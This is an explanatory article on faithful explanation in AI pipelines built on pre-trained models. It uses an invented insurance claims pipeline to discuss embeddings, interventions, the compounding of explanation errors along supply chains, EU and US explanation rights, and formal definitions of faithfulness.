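# Faithful explanation of meaning in pipelines built on pre-trained models

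## Pipelines, pre-trained models and kinds of explanation

Many AI systems are pipelines in which one model turns a text or an image into something that carries meaning, such as a list of numbers, a label or a sentence, and further models or programs act on the result. An explanation of a pipeline's output is faithful if it reports what the output depended on. An explanation can be clear and convincing without being faithful, and longer pipelines have more places where this can happen.

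### Pre-trained models and their reuse

Most of these chains contain at least one pre-trained model, which its developers trained on broad data and other people reuse, often unchanged, as one part of a larger system. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) called the most adaptable of these "foundation models", because such a model is unfinished in itself and serves as the base for many task-specific ones. The training mostly needs no human labels. BERT, an early language model from Google, learned by predicting words that its developers had blanked out of ordinary sentences, and what it learned proved useful for many other tasks, including Google's web search.

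An engineer who reuses such a model can freeze it, leaving its weights (the numbers set by training) unchanged, and use it as an encoder, a component that turns inputs into vectors. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model that maps text, images, audio and video to vectors. Its audio encoder is a frozen, bit-for-bit copy of one from the Gemma 4 family.

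Fine-tuning is the more laborious option, in which the engineer trains the model further on examples of the task. *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (2026) describes a case from health insurance. Experts selected the passages of plan documents that determine whether a treatment is covered. After about 48 hours of training on their selections, Longformer, a language model for long documents, could assign each passage a probability of being the deciding one.

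A prompt, an instruction in ordinary language, is often enough to adapt a large language model to a task without changing its weights. Bommasani and colleagues trace this to GPT-3, whose 175 billion parameters made such adaptation possible, although nobody had specifically trained the model for it or foreseen it.

All of these are common in insurance, the field of the example below. EIOPA (2026), the European Union's supervisory authority for insurance and pensions, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds already used generative AI, though mostly as proofs of concept. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), 38% of respondents supplied a model with retrieved documents, 21% fine-tuned one, and 27% used pre-trained models with neither. A system built in any of these ways inherits the defects of the underlying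 model, as Bommasani and colleagues warn.

### A claims pipeline

A pipeline is a system in which the output of one model or program is the input of the next. Each model or program is a stage, and what one stage passes to the next is an interface. Researchers also use the term "compound AI systems", which Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, apply to language models combined with retrievers, tools, agents and orchestrators. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) treats the term as overlapping with "language model pipelines". It also points to a technical difference between these systems and a single neural network. Inside one network, derivatives show how a small change in the input changes the output. Compound systems contain components that have no derivatives, such as a program that picks the top two items from a list, so explanation methods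 that rely on derivatives cannot trace effects through those components.

The following example and its numbers are invented. A policyholder writes to her insurer: "While we were away last weekend a pipe under the kitchen sink burst, and the water ruined the floor." She enters 640 euros on the claim form. Her policy has about forty clauses. Clause 12 covers a sudden escape of water from pipes, and clause 17 excludes damage from slow leaks. The insurer's pipeline has four stages.

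| Stage | What it does | What it passes on | What people take that to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding model (frozen) | Turns the letter into a vector | 768 numbers | The content of the letter |
| Retriever | Compares this vector with a stored vector for each clause | The two clauses with the highest scores, 12 and 17 | The clauses relevant to the claim |
| Language model (prompted) | Takes in the letter and the two clauses | The label "escape of water", then a reason with a citation of clause 12 | The type of claim and the grounds for it |
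| Rule | Checks the label against a list of covered types and the sum against a limit of 1,000 euros | "Approve" or "refer to a person" | The insurer's decision |

The reason in this case runs: "The damage came from a pipe that burst suddenly, which clause 12 covers."

A semantic output is a stage's output that people take to mean something, as shown in the last column of the table. People take the vector to represent what the letter is about, the retrieved clauses to be the relevant ones, and the label to name a kind of event. The amount of 640 euros is not a semantic output, because the customer typed it in and no model had to interpret anything.

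Any explanation of a decision depends on how the stages are connected. The letter influences the language model directly and through the clauses that the retriever chose because of it. The rule uses only the label and the sum. The reason and the citation go into the file and to the policyholder, but no stage acts on them, so a different reason after the same label would not have changed the decision.

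Working systems resemble this one in outline. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* describes a chain for simple, frequent claims. Software extracts the text of uploaded invoices, AI models check fields such as the date and policy number against policy data, and uncertain cases go to human experts. Allianz reports that fully automated processing accounted for 49.7% of claims in its German pet insurance in 2025. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a longer chain, used in Australia for claims for food spoiled after power cuts. Seven AI agents check cover, weather records and signs of fraud and work out a payment. The last agent writes a summary of what the others decided, and a person then makes the payment decision. The explanation is an interface here because somebody acts on it.

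Published designs differ most in where they send the retrieved text. *From Policy to Logic* sends the passages to a rule engine that parses them deterministically. *ClauseLens* (2025), a system for pricing reinsurance, uses a frozen retriever and sends the same legal clauses to both the component that sets the quote and a separate module that writes the justification. The quote may not have depended on the clauses that the justification mentions, even though both components receive the same text. *InsClaimBench* (2026), a benchmark for car, property and health claims, accordingly assesses models separately at different levels of the chain from claim file to payout.

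### Embeddings and cosine similarity

The vector at the first interface is an embedding, a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a text or an image. To embed a text, EmbeddingGemma 2, for example, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector of 512 numbers for each. Its 24 layers then update each token's vector using all the others. Finally, the model averages the vectors into one, converts that to 768 numbers and scales it to length 1.

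Training gives the positions their meaning. Developers collect pairs that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, and adjust the weights so that the vectors of each pair move closer together and those of mismatched pairs move apart. The meaning of "close" in the finished model therefore depends on the pairs they chose.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two vectors u and v it is

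cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v, the dot product, multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The value runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 when both vectors point the same way. Suppose embeddings had three numbers instead of 768, with (2, 1, 2) for the letter, (1, 2, 2) for clause 12, (2, −1, 2) for clause 17 and (1, −2, 2) for a clause on theft. All four have length 3. The letter and clause 12 give (2 + 2 + 4) / 9 = 0.89; clause 17 scores 0.78 and the theft clause 0.44. The retriever passes on clauses 12 and 17. Both are about water from pipes, though one grants cover and the other withdraws it.

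The sum 2 + 2 + 4 also shows why a similarity score is awkward to explain. The 4 comes from multiplying a 2 in the letter's vector by a 2 in the clause's, so it cannot be attributed to either text alone. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* that scoring the parts of one input is not enough, and that an explanation has to score pairs of parts, one from each text. They add that a high score may reflect the same meaning, relatedness, relevance to a question or shared words.

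The gap between the similarity score and meaning is easiest to see when there is one right answer. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested whether 24 embedding models give higher similarity to nearer quantities, using short phrases such as "2 meters" and "7 meters". The best model ordered 75% of the comparisons correctly and the average model 68%, where guessing would give 50%. Two of the most downloaded models scored 2.5 litres as more similar to 7.5 litres than to 3 litres, presumably because the strings look alike. Reweighting the dimensions to suit the task helped little. The phrases had no context, so the result does not show that retrieval of policy clauses fails, but it does rule out treating a cosine of 0.89 as a measurement of how much two texts agree.

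### Interventions

An intervention is a deliberate change to an input or an internal state, made to find out how the output depends on it. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024), a survey of methods for explaining language systems, describes a counterfactual text as the result of a targeted intervention that leaves everything else equal. If f is a stage with a numerical output, x the original input and x′ the changed one, the effect of the change is f(x) − f(x′). Suppose the language model gives the label "escape of water" a probability of 0.93, and replacing "burst" with "had been dripping for months" lowers it to 0.35. The effect of that edit is 0.93 − 0.35 = 0.58.

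Keeping everything else equal takes some care in a pipeline. Editing the letter changes its embedding, so the retriever may return different clauses. If it does, the figure of 0.58 mixes the effect of the wording with that of the new clauses. To separate the two effects, one can edit the letter but give the language model the old clauses, or keep the letter and replace clause 12 with another. The second method is an intervention at an interface and requires access to the inside of the pipeline, which the insurer has but the policyholder does not.

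### What "explain this" can mean

Calderon and Reichart define explaining as extracting insights into a mechanism of the system and communicating them to the people concerned in terms they understand. They use "mechanism" for either the whole system or a single component, and the explanation needed depends on which one the person is asking about.

An engineer at the insurer may want to know why the language model gave the label "escape of water" and not "slow leak". This question concerns one stage, and a good answer refers only to that stage's inputs, such as particular words in the letter or a clause in the prompt.

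An auditor may ask what an output means, such as what the embedding represents or what a score of 0.89 stands for. The answer has to hold across many letters, and it can be right without explaining any decision. For instance, a small classifier might recover the writer's age from the embeddings of letters. The embeddings then contain information about age, but as Calderon and Reichart point out for findings of this kind, a model may encode a property without using it for its prediction.

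The policyholder wants to know why the insurer approved her claim or referred it to a person, so an explanation for her has to cover every stage. A correct answer to the engineer's question may be useless to her. If she had claimed 1,200 euros, the rule would have referred the case whatever the label, and even the best possible explanation of the label would not have explained the referral. The retriever might also miss clause 12 and return only clause 17, so that the language model answers "slow leak" and cites clause 17. An explanation of the model's output would correctly name clause 17, but it would leave out the retriever's mistake, which decided the case.

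Research leans towards questions about whole systems. Calderon and Reichart used a language model to sort roughly 2,000 papers on explaining language systems, and about two-thirds of the recent ones explain how an output depends on an input. That description applies equally to the label and the approval, so an "input-output" explanation must specify which input and which output it covers.

### Forms of explanation

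Explanations of these systems come in a handful of forms. Here each answers the engineer's question about the label "escape of water".

- An attribution gives every part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output: "burst" 0.41, "pipe" 0.22, "weekend" 0.01.
- A rationale is a selected part of the input, offered as the reason: "a pipe under the kitchen sink burst".
- A named concept is a property with a human-readable name and a score, standing between input and output: "sudden event" 0.9, "wear and tear" 0.1.
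- A self-explanation is a reason that the language model writes for its own output: "The damage came from a pipe that burst suddenly."
- A citation points to a source that is supposed to support the output: clause 12.

Attributions used to be the dominant kind of explanation, but textual explanations have spread quickly since large language models arrived, probably because a prompt is enough to produce one. Calderon and Reichart found textual explanations, including rationales, in 31% of the language research papers from 2023 and 2024 that use these models, and in 49% of such papers from other fields. They worry about how quickly researchers have adopted these explanations, since it is still disputed whether they are faithful. Methods based on causal reasoning, including interventions, appear in only 5% of the papers from language research and 2% of those from other fields.

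When explanations are in words, it also matters whether the system explains or predicts first. Calderon and Reichart distinguish between systems that explain first and then predict from the explanation alone, and systems that predict first or do both together. The invented pipeline predicts first. A language model produces its text token by token, and it has already written the label by the time it writes "burst suddenly", so the explanation cannot have influenced the label. If the insurer had the model write the explanation before the label, the explanation could affect the label, but finding out whether it did would require intervening on the explanation.

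## Why a chain of models needs explaining

The usual reasons for explaining a model also apply to pipelines. Calderon and Reichart group them by purpose: developers want to fix faults, businesses want sound and lawful decisions, scientists want to learn from the patterns a model has learned, and society has an interest in fair and safe systems. A chain adds other difficulties, because one stage can pass on a mistake about meaning that no later stage can detect, and the organisation that makes the decision often has no access to the model that shaped it. That model may also be used in many other products.

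### Mistakes that later stages cannot detect

A program can reject input of the wrong form, such as a word where it needs a number. But a mistake about meaning passes this check because the input has the right form. If the language model in the claims pipeline labels a burst pipe "slow leak", the label is valid, so the rule processes the claim as a slow leak.

The misordered quantities that Opitz and Michail found are real mistakes of this sort, since a retriever would sort by a similarity score even if it were wrong. Such errors also accumulate. Suppose the retriever finds the right clause for 95% of letters, and the language model labels 95% of those letters correctly but mislabels all the letters for which the retriever failed. The pipeline then gets about 90% right (0.95 × 0.95), and the retriever causes roughly half of the failures.

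*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) outlines a longer chain for hiring. One tool reads scanned documents, a second extracts the relevant text, a third predicts the candidate's quality, and a hiring tool makes the recommendation. The example is hypothetical, but if the first tool misread a date, the error could slightly lower the candidate's quality score with no sign that anything had gone wrong.

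### One company scores, another decides

Hopkins and colleagues use the term "AI supply chain" for a network of organisations that contribute models, datasets and services to a product. An Austrian case shows how this division of labour can affect a customer. A mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by another company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company gave her a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". The Vienna court that heard her case saw clear signs that this was untrue. The information she received showed very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had classed her as unable to afford even 10 euros a month. If that court was right about the facts,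 the explanation she received did not describe the assessment that led to the refusal.

Information can also get lost when every company is honest. Hopkins and colleagues studied a company that has to explain its decisions but can examine only its own model, so it must build on the explanations its suppliers send. They used local linear explanations, which describe how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. LIME, a popular method of this kind, makes many small random changes to an input, records the model's outputs and fits a linear formula to them.

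Combining such explanations means multiplying the effects along the chain. Suppose a supplier estimates that one more unit of income raises its credit score by 0.5 points, when the true figure is 0.4. The lender estimates that each of those points raises its approval score by 3, when the true figure is 2.5. The combined explanation gives income an effect of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, but the true effect is 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, so errors of 25% and 20% produce a combined error of 50%. If one estimate had been too high and the other too low, the errors would have partly cancelled.

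Hopkins and colleagues prove a bound for a chain of d models in which each company's explanation contains random, independent errors that average zero. Under some further assumptions, including that the models are smooth, the expected squared error of the combined explanation is at most

aᵈ⁻¹ · e + b · (1 + a + a² + … + aᵈ⁻²),

where e is the expected squared error of the first supplier's explanation. The constants a and b depend on how noisy the explanations are and on how strongly the models react to their inputs. With a = 2, b = 1 and e = 1, the bound is 3 for two models and 15 for four. The growth is exponential only if a is greater than 1, so a chain of models that react weakly to their inputs, with precise explanations, may lose little.

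They then simulated supply chains with small neural networks and synthetic data. In each of 50 trials, they took 100 inputs and compared the combined explanation with the one LIME gives someone with access to the whole chain. The two agreed less as the chain grew longer and as each model had more suppliers. The researchers also measured how much a person following each explanation would have to change their data to reverse the decision, and the change was consistently larger with the combined explanation.

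These networks did not make predictions about anything real, so the simulation does not show how much information commercial chains lose. A company could explain the whole chain at once by querying its suppliers' models directly, but the simulation rests on Hopkins and colleagues' assumption that it will avoid this, because LIME can need hundreds or thousands of queries for one explanation. If the law requires explanations, they argue, regulators must either limit how deep and wide the chains become or hold every supplier to an accuracy standard that gets stricter as the chain grows.

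### One model in many products

EmbeddingGemma 2 shares its audio encoder with the Gemma 4 family, so a recording that the encoder represents badly can cause problems in both, and in products that other companies build on them. Those companies may be unable to fix the problems. Hopkins and colleagues point out that an update to an upstream model can break downstream products, and that a downstream company may not be able to restore the old behaviour by changing only its own part.

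Shared origins are also easy to overlook, since a company usually knows its direct suppliers but not its suppliers' suppliers. An insurer might buy a second tool to check the first without knowing that both run on the same base model. Their agreement would then be weak evidence that either is right.

Decisions by the maker of the base model can have less obvious effects. Hopkins and colleagues examined base models that satisfy a fairness criterion, such as making predictions that do not vary with a person's sex. Companies that fine-tune such a model can undo the constraint, but they then do less well on their other aims. The constraint changes the trade-off between performance and fairness even for a company that defines fairness differently. An explanation of the finished product that begins with the fine-tuning would leave out this influence.

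### What the law requires

In the United States, a creditor who refuses a loan must send the applicant a notice stating the "principal reasons" for the refusal. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, read both the regulation and the purposes of the legislation behind it as requiring reasons that accurately reflect the basis of the model's decision. On that reading, the law requires faithful explanations but does not settle how to test for faithfulness, and the available tests can give conflicting results. A chain of models adds another problem. If a lender relies on a score from a supplier, "your score was too low" may faithfully explain the last stage without telling the applicant what lowered the score.

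European law had to deal with this division between scoring and deciding. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over decisions that rest solely on automated processing. A credit agency could object that it only calculates scores, and its client could object that the agency does the scoring. The Court of Justice addressed the first objection in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), a 2023 case about a German credit agency. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, the court ruled that the scoring itself counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract.

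In CK's case (C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that she has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful, and the Court added that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain any difference between the real profiling and the result it had communicated to her. The right is meant to let people contest a decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it may be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result.

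The Vienna court's expert had also wanted CK to receive the formula, the value she had been given for each factor, and a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, which would have let her check the explanation. The Court of Justice did not make this list compulsory. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the interests in each case, and national law cannot exclude access in all such cases. A customer may therefore receive an explanation she can understand, while only a judge or regulator sees enough to tell whether it is faithful.

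The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the organisation that uses an AI system (the "deployer"). Article 86, which RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* reproduces, covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of certain high-risk systems and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Someone who believes such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand an explanation of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and of the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include analysing CVs and assessing loan applications, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). The right applies even if the decision is not fully automated, so a deployer cannot avoid it just by having an employee make the final decision. But the deployer may know little about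 a system it bought, and has to get the missing information from the supplier.

Opinions differ on how much this right will add. The consumer federation BEUC insists in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a research programme on automated decision-making, predicts limited practical impact because the GDPR already contains an equivalent right and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems.

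It is also unclear whether the right already applies. The Austrian social ministry's consumer manual, Sozialministerium (2025), gave its start date as 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union published the AI Omnibus, a regulation that amends the Act. For the kinds of system that Article 86 covers, the Omnibus postpones the first three sections of Chapter III, which classify systems as high-risk and set out the resulting duties, to 2 December 2027. The rest of the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Article 86 is not in the postponed sections and the Omnibus does not amend it, so on a literal reading the right has applied since August 2026.

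A deployer could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply in December 2027. It could also cite the amended Article 111, which exempts high-risk systems in use or on the market before the rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards, with separate provisions for public authorities. An existing credit-scoring system might therefore stay outside Article 86 well beyond 2027, though both arguments remain unsettled.

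### When an explanation has to be faithful

Shanklin and colleagues hold that most uses of explanations require faithfulness, particularly when someone treats the explanation as evidence of why a model behaved as it did. If the explanation is unfaithful, a developer looking for the cause of a wrong prediction may try to fix a part that works. A person contesting a refusal may base the appeal on a factor that played no role in it. A doctor checking whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence may rely on the diagnosis for the wrong reasons.

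Some uses of explanations depend less on faithfulness. Calderon and Reichart mention a study in which researchers interpreted a model's representations of Facebook posts and identified boredom as a risk factor for suicidal thoughts. Other researchers can test that hypothesis on new data about people, and its truth does not depend on whether the interpretation described the model correctly. Likewise, a claims handler can check the statement "clause 12 covers burst pipes" against the policy. The statement may help her see that an approval is correct even if the model approved the claim for a different reason, but it gives her no reason to trust the model with the next letter.

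Companies also explain their systems to win goodwill. Calderon and Reichart give the example of Facebook's tool "Why am I seeing this ad" and describe the link between interpretability and trust as well documented. Trust alone is a poor goal, because an explanation can raise it for right and wrong outputs alike. For example, claims handlers might review 100 labels, of which 80 are right. Without explanations, they accept 70 of the right labels and 8 of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 77 of the right labels and 15 of the wrong ones. They now accept 92 labels instead of 78, but they still make 82 correct judgements, counting right labels accepted and wrong labels rejected.

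These figures are invented, but they show why a study of reliance has to count right and wrong outputs separately. Shanklin and colleagues' warning about doctors is an argument about what could happen, and it includes no estimate of how often an unfaithful explanation leads people to accept a wrong output, or whether a faithful one would protect them.

### Testing instead of explaining

For some purposes, such as approving a system or monitoring its performance, there is a strong case for testing a pipeline rather than explaining it. Calderon and Reichart describe a regulator who only needs to know that a model performs about equally well for two groups of people. She can compare the results without knowing the cause of each decision. An insurer could extend this to its whole pipeline by collecting 1,000 letters for which experts have agreed on the right outcome, counting the errors, and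 repeating the test after every update. It would need no access to its suppliers' models and no explanations from them. It would also avoid the risk of a convincing but false explanation misleading someone.

Testing is less useful for individual decisions. Even if the pipeline decides 97% of the test letters correctly, a policyholder whose claim it handled badly cannot tell that hers is one of the errors, and the rights described above belong to her as an individual. An engineer also cannot tell from an error rate which stage to repair. Tests also cover only the situations somebody thought to include. A faithful explanation might reveal that the label depends on the writer's spelling, which nobody had thought to vary, and the testers could then add letters with spelling mistakes.

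The explanation that the Court of Justice suggested for CK combines the two approaches. To find out how different data would have changed her score, Dun & Bradstreet would have to rerun the assessment with those data. This would test the system, and the result would explain her score. The phone operator could not run this test on its own, because the model that produced the score belongs to another company.

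## What makes an explanation faithful

A language model has billions of weights and no readable record of what its outputs depended on, so researchers have to test explanations indirectly. Every test rests on some assumption about what counts as a reason for a model's output.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that faithfulness should be kept separate from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. Suppose an engineer trains a second model on human-written explanations and uses it to add a reason to each label in the claims pipeline. The reasons will sound like those of a competent claims handler, but nothing in the training connects them to how the first model chose the label. If the first model chose "escape of water" because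 the letter mentions a weekend, then "weekend" is the faithful explanation, but a claims handler would probably dismiss it.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human approval cannot measure faithfulness. If people understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation was faithful, they would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject comparing explanations with the words that human experts marked as important. Experts mark the words that should have determined the output, so a faithful explanation of a wrong output would score badly.

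Explanations can help people make better decisions without being faithful, so better decisions do not show that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users make better decisions because they are more inclined to trust outputs with sensible-looking highlights, although the highlights have no connection with the model's reasons. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) accordingly treats "utility" as a separate property. Confusing faithfulness with plausibility can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case may be a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and believes that the explanation shows the model's reasoning.

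### Assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed the existing tests of faithfulness and found three assumptions underneath them, which they set out without vouching for them.

One assumption behind tests of faithfulness is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. An explanation method would then be unfaithful if it gave different explanations for two models that always make the same predictions. But testers can compare models only on the inputs they have. If "burst" and "suddenly" always occur together in a set of 1,000 letters, two models might agree on every letter even though one relies on "burst" and the other on "suddenly". A faithful method would explain the two models differently, and so would fail this test. People make the same assumption when they judge a simplified stand-in, such as a short decision tree, by how often it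 reaches the original model's decision. A tree that matches 98% of the model's decisions may still use different reasoning to reach them.

Another assumption is that a model treats similar inputs alike if and only if its reasoning about them is similar. If the policyholder had written "damaged the floor" instead of "ruined the floor" and the label had stayed the same, the explanation should not switch from "burst" to "weekend". This is reasonable for a steady model, but an erratic model may really have switched, and a faithful explanation would then have to switch too. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that tests based on this assumption can disprove faithfulness with a few bad cases but could prove it only by covering an enormous number of inputs. The tests are also hard to apply to text because a word, unlike a pixel's brightness, cannot be changed by a tiny amount.

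The last assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Under this assumption, a tester can delete the words with the highest scores and expect the output to change. But in "the pipe had not burst", the effect of "burst" depends on "not", so no separate score for either word can be quite right.

Researchers have mostly used these assumptions to find a counterexample and declare a method unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive. An explanation is simpler than the model it explains and so loses information, which means the two will always diverge on some inputs. They call for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes-or-no verdict, either for a particular model and task or for a particular range of inputs. An insurer might find, for example, that a method works well on short letters about burst pipes and badly on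 long letters about several kinds of damage, and could then decide when to use it. Jacovi and Goldberg left open how to calculate such degrees.

### Causal and semantic faithfulness

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) give a formal definition with numerical thresholds in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They work at Guide Labs, which sells interpretable models, and their definition suits the kind of model the company builds.

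A concept can be defined as a variable inside the model paired with a description for people. The variable might be a number that the model computes on the way to its output. The description consists of a short label, a one-sentence definition and some typical words. Causal faithfulness concerns the variable and its effects, and semantic faithfulness concerns the description.

Suppose the language model in the claims pipeline had such variables. Its score for the label "escape of water" is 5.0, before it converts scores into probabilities. The variable "sudden event" contributes 3.0, "household plumbing" contributes 1.2, and a remainder without a name contributes 0.8. In general,

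ℓ = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ + ρ,

where ℓ is the score, each φ is the contribution of one concept, and ρ is the remainder.

One of the three conditions for causal faithfulness is that the variable must take part in the computation that produces the output. Madsen and colleagues call this nativeness. The writer's age does not meet this condition if a classifier can predict it from an embedding but the later stages don't use it.

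The explanation must also predict the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out. According to the contributions above, switching off "sudden event" should lower the score by 3.0. The engineer switches it off, runs the model again and observes a fall of 2.9. If Δ is the observed change and Δ̂ the predicted one, the condition is

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ,

where ξ is a tolerance that somebody has set in advance. The error here is 0.1, so the explanation passes with a tolerance of 0.2 and fails with one of 0.05. In a model that simply adds up its concepts to get the score, the error is zero by arithmetic.

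Finally, the model's training must have prepared it for such interventions. If the engineer cuts "burst" out of the letter and leaves a gap, a model trained only on text without gaps receives an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything in its training. Its output may then reflect the unfamiliar gap rather than the importance of the word. BERT is better prepared for this test because it was trained to fill in blanks. When changing internal variables, the engineer has to stay within the range of values that normally occur.

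Semantic faithfulness adds two conditions. Each description must fit what its variable encodes, and the described variables must together account for at least a stated share of the output, with the remainder reported. In the example, they account for 4.2 of 5.0, or 84%. Without the second condition, an explanation could qualify as faithful by accurately describing two concepts that together contribute only 0.5 of the 5.0.

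Madsen and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two kinds of faithfulness with a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. In a system that scores job applications, for example, such a variable might add 1.0 to the score if the applicant mentions a sport, and another 0.5 if the text suggests that the applicant is a man. A man and a woman who both mention playing tennis would then get 1.5 and 1.0 from it. The explanation "sports: 1.5" is causally faithful for the man, because switching off the variable lowers his score by 1.5, and "sports: 1.0" is causally faithful for the woman in the same way. But anyone who relies on the label will conclude that gender played no part, when it accounts for the whole difference between the two scores.

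Switching the variable on and off would never expose this, because the predicted and observed effects always match. An auditor would have to change the application itself, for instance by replacing a man's name with a woman's while keeping the mention of tennis, and check whether the "sports" variable changed. Researchers call such hidden content "leakage".

The definition gives Jacovi and Goldberg's call for degrees a concrete form, but whoever applies it must still choose the tolerance and the share, and almost any explanation will pass if those choices are generous. The company's case against explaining ordinary models after the fact also depends heavily on the condition about training. Most pre-trained models have not been trained on gaps or on edited internal variables, so many explanations that rely on them fail almost by definition. This is a fair objection to deleting words, but it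 has less force against an edit such as replacing "burst" with "had been dripping for months", which produces an ordinary letter that a broadly trained model may handle well.

A model built to meet the conditions needs checking too. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody verifies it. Their example is attention, a mechanism that weights the words of an input against each other. Some researchers treated these weights as built-in explanations, but later experiments cast doubt on that interpretation. Madsen and colleagues limit their guarantee to specified questions about a model, such as which concepts contributed to an output, and do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

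### Other meanings of "faithful"

Researchers also use the word for properties that have nothing to do with explaining a model.

| What people call faithful | What it has to match | How it could fail in the claims pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation | What the output depended on | The reason names the burst pipe, but the label depended on "weekend" |
| A summary | The text it condenses | A summary of the claim gives the sum as 460 euros instead of 640 |
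| An answer based on supplied text | The passages in the prompt | The model states that clause 12 covers theft |
| A model's treatment of meaning | What the input means | The label stays "escape of water" when the letter describes a slow leak |

*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) uses "faithful" to describe answers based on supplied text. The researchers removed cues to particular people, places and things from the training data so that their models would rely less on parametric memory, the information a model retains from training rather than takes from its prompt. Accuracy on a benchmark for detecting unsupported statements rose by up to 10.4%. This is a gain in keeping to the evidence, but it does not establish whether an explanation of any given answer would be faithful.

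The last row of the table draws on *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering* (Chaturvedi, Saha and colleagues, 2022), which called a model "semantically faithful" if its answers follow from the meaning of the text. (Madsen and colleagues use nearly the same phrase for a description that fits its variable.) The researchers tested BERT and two similar models, RoBERTa and XLNet, each in two sizes, on questions about short stories. Human annotators had marked the passage that answers each question. The researchers cut everything after that passage, so that the story could not repeat the information later, and then deleted the passage too, which made "unknown" the right answer.

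One story is about a kitten called Cotton who lives in a barn. XLNet correctly answered "no" when asked whether she lived alone, and gave the same answer after the researchers removed the sentence containing that information. Across all the questions, the six models still gave the original answer in 44% to 58% of cases, compared with 67% to 79% when the passage was present.

Part of this result may come from the test's design. Most answers were words that the models had to copy from the story, so if the deletion removed the answer, the researchers put it back at the end as a loose fragment. A model could pick out the fragment because it looked odd. On a second set of questions, about Wikipedia paragraphs, the larger RoBERTa model gave the expected answer more often after the deletion (70%) than before it (65%). When the researchers put the answer in a newly written sentence instead, the figure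 fell to 18%. On the stories, however, the six models still gave the original answer in 28% to 46% of cases with such sentences, so the fragment cannot explain the whole result.

Chaturvedi and colleagues also rewrote passages so that the right answer changed from yes to no or the reverse. One question asked whether anyone had broken into a house. The rewrite replaced a door that someone had "apparently kicked in" with an open door through which the killers might have been invited. Accuracy on 275 such questions fell by about 20 percentage points for all six models. For text-davinci-003, a much larger model from OpenAI, it fell from 94% to 62%. After extra training to answer "unknown" on stories with deleted passages, the models gave their original answer after deletion in 5% or 6% of cases. The training did not significantly change accuracy on the rewritten passages.

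Suppose a model in these experiments had quoted the sentence about Cotton's company as the reason for its answer. The quotation would be true to the story and plausible as a reason, but the model did not need the sentence to reach that answer. This does not show that the model ignored the sentence, since the model may have used it when it was present and guessed when it was missing.

Newer models still tend to answer when evidence is missing. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) removed examples from linguistic puzzles and told three frontier models to abstain if the remaining context was insufficient. The models almost never abstained, but many of the removed examples were redundant, so the puzzles were often still solvable. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) removed classes of words, such as nouns, from the evidence for biomedical yes-or-no questions. Accuracy stayed at 97% to 100% on questions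 whose correct answer was yes. Almost all the errors were on questions whose correct answer was no, which the models increasingly answered with yes. An evaluation with mostly "yes" questions would have made the models look almost unaffected by the missing words. These tasks differ from those of 2022, so the results do not measure how much models have improved.

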